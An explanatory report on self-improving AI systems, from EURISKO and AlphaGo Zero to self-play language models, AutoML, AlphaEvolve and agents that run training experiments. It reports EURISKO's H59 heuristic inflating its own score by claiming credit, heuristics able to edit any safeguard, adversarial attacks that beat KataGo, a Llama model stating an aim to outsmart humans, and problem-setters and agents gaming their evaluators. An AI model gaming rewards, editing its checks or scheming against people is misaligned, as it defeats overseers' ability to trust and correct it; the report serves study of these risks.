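Lenat described how EURISKO changed one of its heuristics and what it learned from the change. EURISKO had often used a heuristic called H12 successfully, and another of its heuristics was to generalise anything that had often worked. It therefore added generalising H12 to its task list.

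Like other heuristics, H12 had a quick check for whether it might be relevant and a more careful check for whether it was. The quick check joined its conditions with AND. EURISKO made a copy of H12 that used OR instead. For example, if the original was worth considering only when a concept was new and had few examples, the copy would be worth considering when either was true.

The copy passed its quick check much more often, as expected. But it was truly relevant no more often than H12, and its quick check was not noticeably faster, so the change only added wasted careful checks. EURISKO detected this from its records and deleted the copy.

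It then wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake. One banned replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions, another banned generalising the quick check, and a third, much broader, banned changing the main connective in any slot. Most such rules were likely to be wrong or too extreme, so EURISKO followed each one only some of the time and recorded the results. It eventually kept the AND/OR rule and a variant of the quick-check rule.

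This was recursive self-improvement on a very small scale. The failed edit produced a rule about how to make edits, which made EURISKO less likely to waste time on similar ones but did not give it any new kind of good edit.

### When the program damaged itself

EURISKO was much less successful at editing ordinary program code. Lenat gave it descriptions of 200 common Lisp functions and of about half of its own functions. From these it found that two comparison functions, EQ and EQUAL, were related. EQ checks whether two items are the same object in memory, while EQUAL also accepts separate objects with the same contents. EQ is faster, so EURISKO replaced EQUAL with EQ in parts of its own code. A few of these changes were improvements, but most introduced bugs, because two identical copies of a list no longer counted as equal.

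The program also learned to overwrite basic data that the Lisp system needed, which could destroy the environment it ran in. Lenat concluded that a large program is so delicately balanced that almost any random change will break it. EURISKO rewrote code successfully only where he had already divided it into small slots.

Lenat had hoped that EURISKO would also improve its control code, the most general part of its improvement procedure, which decides which task to work on and which heuristics to apply. He stored this code in units so that the program could edit it, but the attempts "always resulted in bugs". He blamed EURISKO's inadequate knowledge of programming and of how learning works.

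Heuristic H59 caused a different kind of trouble. Soon after EURISKO created it, its Worth rose to 999, almost the maximum. Lenat was excited but could not see why it was so valuable. Whenever another heuristic made a promising conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, and the evaluator raised its score even though it had found nothing.

This was hard to prevent, because the heuristics could edit any part of EURISKO, including any safeguard Lenat added. He eventually had to set aside a small core of code that the rest of the program could not modify.

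Another new heuristic was that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and EURISKO should delete them. It was itself machine-made, and it was one of the first that EURISKO deleted, which solved the problem. Lenat called this lucky. EURISKO could have deleted many of its other new heuristics before that one, and recovering hours or days of work might then have depended on a backup.

### Why the improvements ran out

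In his 1983 paper, Lenat was optimistic and looked forward to more chip design and a third tournament. But EURISKO never achieved sustained self-improvement. Yudkowsky writes that it "ran out of steam" and that Lenat could not push it any further. The evidence for this is less precise than for AM, whose falling hit rate Lenat measured. There are several explanations for why EURISKO stalled.

Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984) emphasises how a program represents its knowledge. Small edits are productive only while useful ideas are short expressions in the program's language. AM's definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page as it built concepts on top of concepts, so its edits stopped working. On this view, EURISKO had to keep inventing better slots as fast as its ideas became more complex. *Doug Lenat* (2023) quotes the pair's conclusion that finding a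 suitable representation is as serious a bottleneck as getting knowledge from people into a machine.

Ken Haase of MIT tested this explanation by building a successor to EURISKO called Cyrano. An early version that stayed close to Lenat's design matched about half of AM's reported performance, which suggests that the published results were real. In a 1986 memo, *Discovery Systems*, Haase called Lenat and Brown's explanation correct but incomplete, because he thought new concepts must also be usable as input by the process that made them, or that process will soon have nothing to work on.

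*Discovery Systems: From AM to CYRANO* (Haase, 1987) gives an example from AM's greatest success, the discovery of numbers. A heuristic called CANONIZE made any two lists of the same size equal by replacing every item with the letter T, so that "apple, pear" and "dog, cat" both became "T, T". Lenat named these rows of Ts "numbers". But CANONIZE could work only with simple differences between lists, such as different items or a different order, and rows of identical Ts have no such differences, so AM never used the heuristic again.

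Yudkowsky attributes this to EURISKO's lack of "insight", the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of the bad options in a search. Its changes were either blind or the product of simple rules, so each improvement led to too few others, which means its gain ratio was below one. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post wrote that Lenat had his own theory, which was why he started his next project, Cyc. According to an online encyclopedia entry by Alex_Altair, Swimmer963 and cubefox, EURISKO needed people to enter many new concepts and heuristics for every subject, so Lenat set out to build Cyc as a database of millions of common-sense facts.

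Lenat and Brown's explanation has the most direct support, because the same program did badly with long slots and well with short ones. But Lenat changed many other things over those six years, and he admitted that it was circular to explain the programs' successes with principles he had drawn from them. Haase's addition is persuasive for AM, where the mechanism is clear, but Cyrano was still unfinished in 1987 and had not shown that a loop built on his principles would keep going. Yudkowsky's explanation is the hardest to test, because "insight" is a name for what a better program would have, and a program that could redesign its own slots when needed might already count as having it.

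According to each of these explanations, EURISKO could start improving itself but needed a person to remove the larger obstacles. Haase thought any such program would eventually have to improve its own search methods, or its performance would decline as it accumulated concepts. EURISKO's attempts to do this succeeded only with individual heuristics and slots.

### The recovered source code

For decades, other researchers had little chance to settle these questions. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to explain its successes and failures. But Haase praised Lenat for returning to AM's problems when most AI researchers moved on. EURISKO was even harder to study because Lenat kept its source code private and later said he had no copy.

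Lenat died in August 2023. That November, a programmer called White_Flame searched for file names from Lenat's thesis and found the code in SAILDART, a public archive of old Stanford computer files. White_Flame explains in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that a password had protected the files until Lenat's death. They included AM, EURISKO and material for Traveller. Another programmer, seveno4, soon got EURISKO to run with almost no changes in a modern version of Interlisp, the dialect of Lisp in which Lenat wrote it. The *EURISKO* page by seveno4 gives instructions for running it.

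The recovered code confirms that EURISKO was a working program, which some people had doubted after years without a copy to examine. Neither programmer reports reproducing the mathematics results or the design of a winning fleet. The archive holds Lenat's Stanford files, but the Traveller runs took place on Xerox machines, so the recovered version may not be the one that won. A faithful repeat would also need someone to delete bad heuristics every morning and reward good ones, as Lenat did.

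## Self-play: from random moves to superhuman games

EURISKO depended on Lenat to review its results and delete its bad rules. A program that learns a board game doesn't need a reviewer, because the rules of the game determine who has won. In October 2017 the AI company DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that used a self-improvement loop to learn Go, a game in which two players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory and capture each other's stones. The program started with random moves, and after three days it played better than any human.

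Earlier versions of AlphaGo first learned from thousands of human games, and one of them, AlphaGo Lee, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Silver and Hassabis's *AlphaGo Zero* (2017) describes a later version that skipped this step and learned only from games against itself, a method known as self-play.

### How the loop works

AlphaGo Zero combines a neural network with a search. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The search looks ahead through possible continuations. The loop, as Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe it in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, has four steps:

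1. Before each move, the search runs 1,600 short simulations of how the game might continue. The network's probabilities steer it towards promising moves, and the network's estimates tell it how good the resulting positions are. The move it settles on is usually much stronger than the network's first guess.
2. The program plays both sides of a whole game in this way, and the rules determine the winner.
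3. Training adjusts the network's weights so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's choices and its estimates come closer to the actual result.
4. The new network guides the next round of searches, which play better and so give the network better moves to copy.

Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 5%, but the search finds that the move captures a large group and uses 60% of its simulations on it. Training then pushes the network's probability for that move from 5% towards 60%. The next time a similar position comes up, the search starts from the updated probability and can use its simulations to look further ahead.

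Training reduces (*z* − *v*)² − ***π*** · log ***p***, plus a small penalty on large weights. *z* is the result of the game (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss), *v* is the network's prediction of it, ***π*** is the list of probabilities from the search, and ***p*** is the network's own list. The first term shrinks as the predictions improve, and the second is smallest when the two lists match.

The loop can start from random weights because the rules add information that the network lacks. Even a game of random moves has a winner, so the network can begin to learn which late positions win. Near the end of a game, the search also reaches finished positions, which can be scored exactly under the rules. Once the network evaluates late positions well, the search can use those evaluations to choose better moves slightly earlier in the game, and accurate evaluation extends back towards the opening.

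DeepMind also tested the network after every 1,000 training steps. The latest version played 400 games against the best one so far and replaced it only if it won more than 55%. An equally strong version would pass by luck about one time in fifty, but that would do no harm.

Only the weights changed in this loop. Training produced the changes, and the results of games tested them. The learning algorithm, search procedure, network structure and rules of Go stayed fixed.

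### What the programs achieved

After three hours of training, the first AlphaGo Zero played like a human beginner, chasing captures. After 19 hours, its games showed the basics of territory and of which groups of stones can survive. After 36 hours, it overtook AlphaGo Lee, which had trained for several months. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human experts' moves. That network predicted human moves more accurately than the self-taught program, but was losing to it within the first day of training.

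DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days and compared the programs on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead corresponds to winning about 75% of games. AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185, against 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee and 4,858 for AlphaGo Master, a version that had started by learning from human games and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network scored 3,055. Search therefore added more than 2,000 points even at the end of training, so it could still find better moves than the network alone.

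AlphaZero applied almost the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, with a separate network for each game. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) reports that it overtook the leading chess program, Stockfish, after four hours of training, and the leading shogi program, Elmo, in under two. These times are short partly because 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips were generating games at once. The table gives the full training runs and the 100-game matches that followed.

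| Program | Training time | Self-play games | Result over 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | 3 days | 4.9 million | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 40 days | 29 million | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |
| AlphaZero, chess | 9 hours | 44 million | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses against Stockfish |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo |
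| AlphaZero, Go | 34 hours | 21 million | 60–40 against the smaller AlphaGo Zero |

AlphaZero also dropped the 400-game test. It always generated games with the newest weights, whether or not they were an improvement, and still became superhuman. With this many exactly scored games, later training can correct an update that makes the network slightly worse.

### How far the case supports the argument

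AlphaGo Zero is strong evidence that an improvement loop can start with no useful skill. Its first network played random moves, and nobody proved that any update would help. The gains built on each other, because each better network produced better games to learn from. Unlike the learning programs that prompted the charge of a "bootstrap fallacy", AlphaGo Zero kept improving until it was far better than human players, and it may not have stalled even then.

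But the conditions were unusually good. The evaluator was exact, took almost no computation, and produced 4.9 million results in three days. Testing whether a new training recipe makes a better language model may take weeks and a great deal of computing power, and produce only one uncertain result. Self-play also supplies an opponent of the right strength at every stage, whereas a beginner who played only champions would lose every game and learn little.

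Neither program improved its own method. People designed the learning algorithm and the search. DeepMind used the network from the three-day run to tune the search settings before the 40-day run, but its engineers designed that step. By Yampolskiy's stricter definition, AlphaGo Zero tuned itself within a fixed algorithm. It also clearly illustrates Chalmers's worry, because a program can become the best Go player in the world without getting any better at designing Go programs.

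### Weaknesses that self-play missed

The rules of Go always determine the winner correctly, but only for games that someone plays. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by self-play in the style of AlphaZero. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs solely to beat it. Each of these adversaries played against a frozen copy of KataGo and used KataGo's network to predict its replies.

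The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. After KataGo was given a simple rule against early passing, the adversary lost all of the next 1,000 games.

The researchers then trained a second adversary against the repaired program. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The adversary won all 1,048 games against the repaired KataGo playing without search. It also won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo with 4,096 "visits" per move (roughly, the number of simulations in its search). At that setting, KataGo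 is much stronger than the best humans. With ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

This adversary plays Go poorly, and human amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its strategy by studying its games and used it unaided to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. The researcher won even after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

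Self-play probably didn't expose the weakness because both sides of each game shared it. If neither side recognises that a ring is in danger, neither attacks it, and the mistake never leads to a loss. A match between old and new versions, like AlphaGo Zero's 400-game test, would fail to expose it for the same reason.

KataGo's developers tried to repair the fault. From December 2022, they started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The old adversary soon lost nearly every game. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the updated networks, and it learned a slightly different version of the same attack. With this version, it won 47% of games against a May 2023 network playing with 4,096 visits.

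Later repairs did little better. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three approaches:

- **More practice with known attacks.** KataGo's developers kept adding such positions to its training. A new ring attack still won 65% of games against the December 2023 network with 4,096 visits, and *Beyond the Board* gives its win rate with 65,536 visits as 27%. After the developers had added that attack to the training too, another won 56% against the May 2024 network with 65,536 visits.
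- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** The researchers alternately trained an adversary and a defender nine times. The final defender beat all the earlier adversaries, but the ninth won 42% of games against it with 65,536 visits. A separately trained adversary won 81% with 512 visits, using less than 5% of the defender's computing power, though only 4% with 4,096.
- **A different kind of network.** KataGo's developer had suggested that its type of network judges groups of stones too locally to understand large rings. The researchers trained a strong Go program on a transformer, a type of network without that restriction. A ring attack beat it in 78% of games with 65,536 visits.

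Tseng and colleagues concluded that the cause probably lies in self-play training, or possibly in deep learning more generally. Their repairs did make attacks take more resources, and they thought that enough varied attacks in training might eventually produce a secure player. Training against a varied population of opponents might also help. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) reports brittle self-play programs in poker and other small games, but its attacker could remove some of the programs' legal moves, which ordinary opponents cannot do.

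KataGo's self-play loop kept producing stronger players despite the program's weaknesses. Its training measured only how well each version beat opponents like itself, and each version got better at that. The weaknesses show that great ability is poor evidence of reliability, even in a game that can be scored without error.

### Language models that set their own problems

In Go, every position is a practice problem, and the rules eventually determine which player won. A language model practising reasoning needs another source of problems and a way to check its answers. One solution is for the model to write its own problems. Two systems from 2025 did this without any human-written practice problems, and they differed most in where they got the correct answers.

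*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one model both sets and solves problems about Python programs. For example, the model might write a program that adds up a list and supply the input 2, 3, 4. Python runs the program and records the output, 9. The system can then hide the output and have the model predict it, or hide the input and have the model find one that gives 9. In a third kind of problem, the model gets several inputs and outputs and has to write the program. Python checks the answers and rejects any problem whose program crashes, uses a forbidden package or gives different outputs when run twice.

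The model earns one reward for solving problems and another for setting problems that are hard but still possible. The reward for setting a problem is zero if the model solves it on every attempt or on none. Otherwise the reward is one minus the success rate, so a problem solved once in eight attempts earns 0.875 and one solved seven times in eight earns 0.125.

Zhao and colleagues gave the system just one example to start with, a program that returns its input unchanged. But their main experiments used versions of Qwen2.5, a family of language models already trained on vast amounts of human text and code. The "zero" in the name refers to the lack of human-written practice problems. AlphaGo Zero began with random weights, so it is a much better example of a system that started out useless.

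The 7-billion-parameter coding version of Qwen2.5 improved its average score on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. Its mathematics score rose by 15.2 points, although all its practice problems were about code. Models trained on human-written coding problems gained only 0.65 points in mathematics on average.

Larger models gained more. The coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights improved by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. On tests similar to the practice problems, the smallest seemed to level off by about 200 training steps, while the other two kept improving. Llama 3.1, a weaker model from another family with 8 billion weights, gained 3.2 points. This pattern is discouraging for crude systems, because the weakest models improved the least despite having the most room to improve.

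In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues tested how much a model benefited from learning to set better problems, the part of the loop closest to recursive self-improvement. A general 7-billion-weight model still wrote its own problems but was trained only to solve them. It scored 45.4, compared with 46.8 for the full system and 39.8 before any training. Most of the gain therefore came from practice at solving problems, and learning to set better ones added only 1.4 points.

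The Llama version also produced some disturbing reasoning, in one case including the stated aim "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Python checks only the answer, so the evaluator could not penalise this. Zhao and colleagues took it as a sign that such systems still need human oversight.

### When the model also supplies the answers

R-Zero, also from 2025, does not use Python. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), it uses no human-written tasks and makes two models from one base model, a Challenger that sets problems and a Solver that answers them. The two train in turns, each frozen while the other learns (*Beyond Uncertainty*, 2026).

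The Solver answers each question several times, and its most common answer counts as correct. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) gives the Challenger's main reward as 1 − 2|*p* − ½|, where *p* is the share of attempts that gave the most common answer. The reward is 1 if five out of ten attempts agree and 0.2 if nine do. The Challenger also receives a penalty for repetitive questions.

This evaluator is much weaker than Python, because a model that gives the same wrong answer six times in ten will train on that answer. The Challenger's reward is also easy to game, because a badly worded question can split the Solver's answers just as a fair but difficult one can. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which adapts R-Zero to images, makes the related criticism that the reward measures how confused the Solver is, which is an unreliable guide to what would help it learn.

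By 2026 researchers were reporting that self-play in language models often levels off or collapses after early gains. *R-Diverse* (2026) attributes this to hidden repetition. These systems check that the questions within a batch differ, but the Challenger, the model that writes the questions, can return to old ones in later batches. It can also change the wording while testing the same skill, for example by turning a problem about trains into one about boats. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites other work that traces the levelling-off of long runs to a problem-setter that games its reward. The paper also argues that a closed loop cannot add information on its own.

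*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) separated two possible causes of collapse: which problems enter the training set, and how the system rewards answers to them. A strict filter on the problems kept training stable with every reward tested, even when the model was rewarded only for agreeing with itself. None of the rewards kept training stable without the filter.

They also found that when the solver's reward depended only on agreement with itself, a problem-setter with access to the correct answers made training collapse faster. A solver can agree with itself perfectly by always giving the same wrong answer. It learned to do this fastest from clean, well-formed problems, so improving the problems did not make up for a bad evaluator.

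The most encouraging result of 2026 comes from mathematics, where the proof checker Lean can determine exactly whether a proof is correct. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), from Stanford University, describes a model with 7 billion weights that invents theorems, tries to prove them, and acts as a "Guide" that scores the invented theorems. The Guide gives higher scores to theorems that are clean, natural and related to target problems the model has not yet solved. This makes the model less likely to drift into inventing theorems that are difficult but pointless.

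In fewer than 80 rounds, the model passed the level where the best ordinary training method would have stopped improving. After 200 rounds, it solved more problems than a model with 671 billion weights that had four attempts at each. A small model can therefore gain a great deal from many rounds of self-play, so the early levelling-off of the smallest Absolute Zero model looks less like a general limit. But this loop had an exact evaluator, and it was given target problems, so it did not have to find its own direction.

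## AutoML: machine search for better learning methods

AlphaGo Zero and its successors improved by changing their weights, but people designed how they learned. AutoML (automated machine learning) searches automatically over such design choices, including a network's architecture (its layers and the connections between them), the rule that adjusts its weights, the settings of that rule, and the mixture of training data. A search program proposes a combination, trains a model with it, scores the model on examples left out of training, and uses the score to choose what to try next.

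Search programs usually don't benefit from their own discoveries, although they are often learning systems themselves and could in principle do so. For example, finding a better image classifier doesn't make the next search any faster.

### Searching for network architectures

*Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) reported the experiment that made AutoML famous. A small network called the controller specifies a larger image-recognition network one choice at a time, such as how many filters a layer has and which earlier layers feed into it. The system builds that network and trains it on 45,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard test with ten classes of object. It then measures the network's accuracy on another 5,000 photographs, which determines the controller's reward. If networks with tall filters tend to score well, the controller becomes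 more likely to propose tall filters.

Zoph and Le trained 12,800 networks this way, 800 at a time, each on its own graphics processor (GPU). The best one got 4.47% of the test images wrong. After the researchers widened its layers, the error fell to 3.65%. That was slightly better than the 3.74% of a similar human design, although another version of that design reached 3.46%. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey, reports that the search took two weeks on 800 GPUs, while *AutoML* (2019) reports 28 days. Either way, the search used more than 10,000 GPU-days.

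The controller improved during the search, and in a control experiment on language modelling it clearly beat random search. But its own architecture and training rule didn't change. In the language experiment, the search found a new memory cell, a component that carries information from one word to the next, which outperformed the LSTM, the standard cell at the time. Zoph and Le tried the new cell in a translation system, where it helped a little, but they don't report trying it in the controller, which was itself an LSTM.

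The controller's learning also mattered less than it first seemed. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, tested a form of random search that learns nothing from one candidate to the next. It picks architectures at random, trains them briefly, drops the weak ones and uses the remaining computing power on the rest. Its error on CIFAR-10 was 2.85%, against a published 2.89% for ENAS, a leading method that also used a trained controller. The two performed almost equally well in language modelling. DARTS, a newer method, did only slightly better than random search. Earlier comparisons had made random search look weak by giving it only a few tries or by training every candidate in full.

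Random search can do this well only if good candidates are common. Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) point out in *AutoML-Zero* that experts had built these search spaces from sophisticated, human-designed layers so that good solutions would be common. Much of the hit rate therefore came from the people who prepared the search spaces, as it did when Lenat split EURISKO's rules into small slots.

### Learning algorithms from empty programs

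Real and colleagues removed most of that preparation. In AutoML-Zero, each candidate is a short program with three parts, which set up the memory, make a prediction, and update the memory after receiving the right answer. The programs are built from 65 operations that people typically learn by the end of high school, such as multiplying a list of numbers by a constant. In the main experiment, every program starts out empty. The search repeatedly picks a few programs at random, copies the one that learns best, usually makes a random change to the copy, and deletes the oldest program.

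Nearly all such programs are useless. Even for a trivial task, good ones can be as rare as one in a trillion. Lenat had thought that a rate of one in a billion would be hopeless in the 1980s. AutoML-Zero found good programs partly because it tested up to 10,000 programs a second on each processor core. Even at that speed, a single core would need about three years to test a trillion. The rest of its advantage came from building on partial successes. On the easiest task, evolution was five times as efficient as random search, and on harder ones random search found nothing.

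Another experiment shows how much the evaluator affects what evolution finds. The researchers generated data with a small "teacher" network and searched for programs that could predict its outputs, using only the operations that such a network needs. When they scored programs on a single teacher, evolution produced a program that already contained that teacher's weights and had nothing left to learn. No fixed set of weights could match many different teachers, so when they scored programs on many, evolution produced backpropagation, the standard method for working out how each weight in a network contributed to an error.

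In the main experiment, the best evolved program distinguished pairs of CIFAR-10 classes with 84.06% accuracy, compared with 82.22% for a simple hand-designed neural network. The evolved program used several techniques that researchers already knew, such as adding noise to the input. People still had to repair some programs before testing them on new data, because a line of code could produce a good setting for the original tasks only by coincidence.

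Each useful discovery became a starting point for later ones, so gains accumulated within a run. But the evolved algorithms never ran the search, which followed the same simple procedure throughout. Real and colleagues name Lenat's and Schmidhuber's self-improving programs as forerunners, but write that their own work dropped the requirement of self-improvement.

### Untrained optimizers that trained each other

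Researchers at Google restored that requirement in work on optimizers, the rules that turn information about a network's errors into changes to its weights. For each weight, training calculates a gradient, which shows how quickly the error would rise if the weight increased. The simplest optimizer multiplies each gradient by a small number, called the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weight. If a weight is 0.50, its gradient is 2 and the learning rate is 0.01, the new weight is 0.50 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.48. Adam, a widely used optimizer, also keeps running averages of past gradients and uses them to adjust the step for each weight.

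A learned optimizer replaces this formula with a small neural network, which takes in the gradient and related information and outputs the change. The network starts with random weights and is useless until it is trained, usually with Adam or another hand-designed optimizer.

In *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute*, Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2020) used Adam to train a learned optimizer on about 6,000 small learning problems. They then used that optimizer in place of Adam to train a new learned optimizer from scratch. It did about as well as Adam for 10,000 steps, then did worse. The researchers compared this to the first time a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a machine can run, is complete enough to compile itself, although their optimizer had gained its skill through training with Adam.

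The next experiment did without Adam. Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*, began with ten learned optimizers whose weights were all random. The training had three levels:

1. A learned optimizer trains ordinary models on a variety of small tasks, such as classifying images or predicting text. The better the models learn, the better its score.
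2. An optimizer from the same population acts as its trainer and adjusts its weights to improve that score.
3. About every three hours, the system compares two optimizers on 100 tasks. It keeps the winner's weights, along with the optimizer that has been training the winner. Half the time, it then switches to another trainer, chosen at random.

At first, the optimizers either learned slowly or diverged, meaning their changes grew out of control, as one would expect when untrained optimizers train each other. After several days, the population matched Adam when Adam used a single learning rate for all tasks. Progress then sped up, because better optimizers were also better trainers. By the end of the ten-day run, they outperformed Adam even when the researchers tuned its learning rate separately for each task.

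These gains did make the next round of improvement better. Chalmers's worry that a system may gain the wrong abilities does not apply here, because a learned optimizer is itself a network whose job is to train networks.

Selection helps explain how a population of untrained optimizers could begin to improve. Most changes made by an untrained optimizer do harm, but a few help, and the comparison on 100 tasks can pick these out without relying on any optimizer to evaluate them. Keeping the winner's trainer also spreads trainers that work. Metz and colleagues credit the population with faster and more stable progress, but they report no run without selection, so how much selection contributed is unknown. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) warns that this kind of selection favours whatever scores best now, which can lead to worse results later in training.

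People designed the selection rule, the structure of the optimizers, the method for calculating gradients and the tasks, and none of these changed. The run used a cluster with 500,000 processor cores for ten days. The win over tuned Adam was on the kinds of task used in training.

Metz and colleagues do not identify a point where progress levelled off, and their results stop with the ten-day run. Progress must level off eventually, because even a perfect optimizer can't reduce a model's error below what the model's design and data allow. More recent results suggest that learned optimizers are still not far ahead of the best hand-designed ones. *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) tests a learned optimizer on small tasks that were not used to train it. On one small language model, its final error was 9% lower than Adam's, but on another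 it was only 0.4% lower (4.250 against 4.268). On one measure of image recognition, an older hand-designed method beat it.

### AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, searches over computer programs. It uses Google's Gemini language models to propose rewrites of a program instead of changing it at random. An automatic evaluator runs and scores each version, and an evolutionary procedure chooses which versions to build on. The procedure and the models' weights stay fixed during the search.

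Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve had found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications in a kernel, a piece of code used to train Gemini. This made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel took up only about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that.

AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so in this case a system did improve the process that produces it. But a 1% saving in training time shortens a 100-day run by only one day. The next Gemini is no more capable unless its developers use the extra day for more training, and the next AlphaEvolve search is hardly any better. The saving in engineers' time may matter more. Work on such kernels used to take experts weeks, and AlphaEvolve reduced it to days of automated experiments.

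AlphaEvolve's other results at Google are also mostly efficiency gains. Google Cloud reports that a better way to schedule data center tasks, found by AlphaEvolve, continuously recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. AlphaEvolve also proposed a change to Google's AI chips, which the chip designers checked for correctness before accepting, according to VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*.

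By 2026, AlphaEvolve had moved from trials to regular use. daily.dev's *AlphaEvolve*, a summary of a Google DeepMind update, lists further work on the next generation of chips and a doubling of training speed for a model at the payments company Klarna. FeedBagel's *AlphaEvolve* adds that the system took two days to find better rules for what a computer should keep in its fast memory, work that had previously taken people months. Better chips should speed up everything Google runs on them, including later AlphaEvolve searches, but neither summary gives a figure for this.

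People still choose the problem, describe it and usually supply a simple starting program. This can be a lot of work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

AlphaEvolve can also evolve search programs instead of answers. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), each evolved program gets a fixed amount of time to look for a mathematical object with a desired property, and its score is the quality of the best one it finds. This produces a better search method for one problem but doesn't change AlphaEvolve's own.

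### Agents that run training experiments

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a small program that lets a coding agent run training experiments by itself. Garry's List's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* describes the project's three important files. One is fixed, a person writes instructions in another, and the agent edits the training code in the third. The agent makes a change, trains a small language model for five minutes, checks the score, and keeps or discards the change.

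*The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 useful changes. The same changes made a somewhat larger model train 11% faster, so at least some of them were real improvements, though a search that keeps the best of many noisy results will also keep some that were merely lucky.

Critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML. He replied that older architecture searches were "totally useless by comparison", because his agent can write any code, use the internet and learn from earlier experiments. The agent is more flexible than a controller choosing filter sizes from a list. But as Kahn points out, it was improving a different and much simpler model, not itself. Notes on the first 700 experiments may help the agent with the next one, but training a small model faster doesn't improve the large model behind the agent. Karpathy expects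 all the leading AI companies to apply the method to their own models.

*A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system at Amazon that works on a much larger model. The system handled the post-training (further training after the main training) of a 30-billion-weight version of NVIDIA's Nemotron for a public contest in solving logic puzzles.

In each round, eight identical agents start from the same training code, which people have checked. One reruns it unchanged, to show how much scores vary by chance, and each of the others tries a different kind of change to the code or data. Another agent then reads all the results and rewrites the search policy, which lists the settings the next round's agents should start from and the ideas they should avoid. The system never overwrites the original code, even with a winning version. An earlier design, in which specialised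 agents built on each other's unfinished work, failed because unnoticed changes accumulated alongside the intended ones.

The system chose its changes using an internal test as well as the contest's public leaderboard, and the two scores came apart in the third round:

| Round | Internal score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting code | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
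| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The system finished eighth out of roughly 4,000 entries, just behind the best human entry at 0.87. In round 3, the agents had unintentionally gamed the evaluator. They raised the internal score mainly by improving the model's results on equation puzzles, where it looked weakest, but this hardly helped on the leaderboard. The policy for round 4 was to accept a lower internal score if the leaderboard score improved, which it did.

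In this reversal, the policy-writing agent sensibly applied a fixed set of rules that people had already written, which told it to trust the leaderboard and to watch the gap between the two scores. Shi and colleagues therefore give it too much credit when they present the reversal as a discovery about what counts as evidence. The leaderboard also both guided the search and supplied the final result, so 0.86 may slightly overstate performance.

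The search improved in one respect, since the policy for round 4 corrected a mistake from round 3. But the leaderboard gains were 0.02, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, with no sign of acceleration. The improved Nemotron also never replaced the model behind the agents, so its better reasoning did not help the search. Shi and colleagues ran the four-round campaign only once.

### Searches that rewrite their own instructions

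*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that can change more of itself. The system designs optimizers for problems where the only information is the score of each attempt, such as tuning a machine without a formula for how it will respond to each setting. One agent edits the optimizer's code. A second, the "hyper agent", edits the first agent's instructions and its own. Both use the same language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose weights don't change.

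After each edit, the system trains, tests and stores the new optimizer, then picks a stored version to edit next. The scoring method and the rule for picking versions stay fixed. An optimizer scores 1 if it gets all the way from its starting point to the best possible answer.

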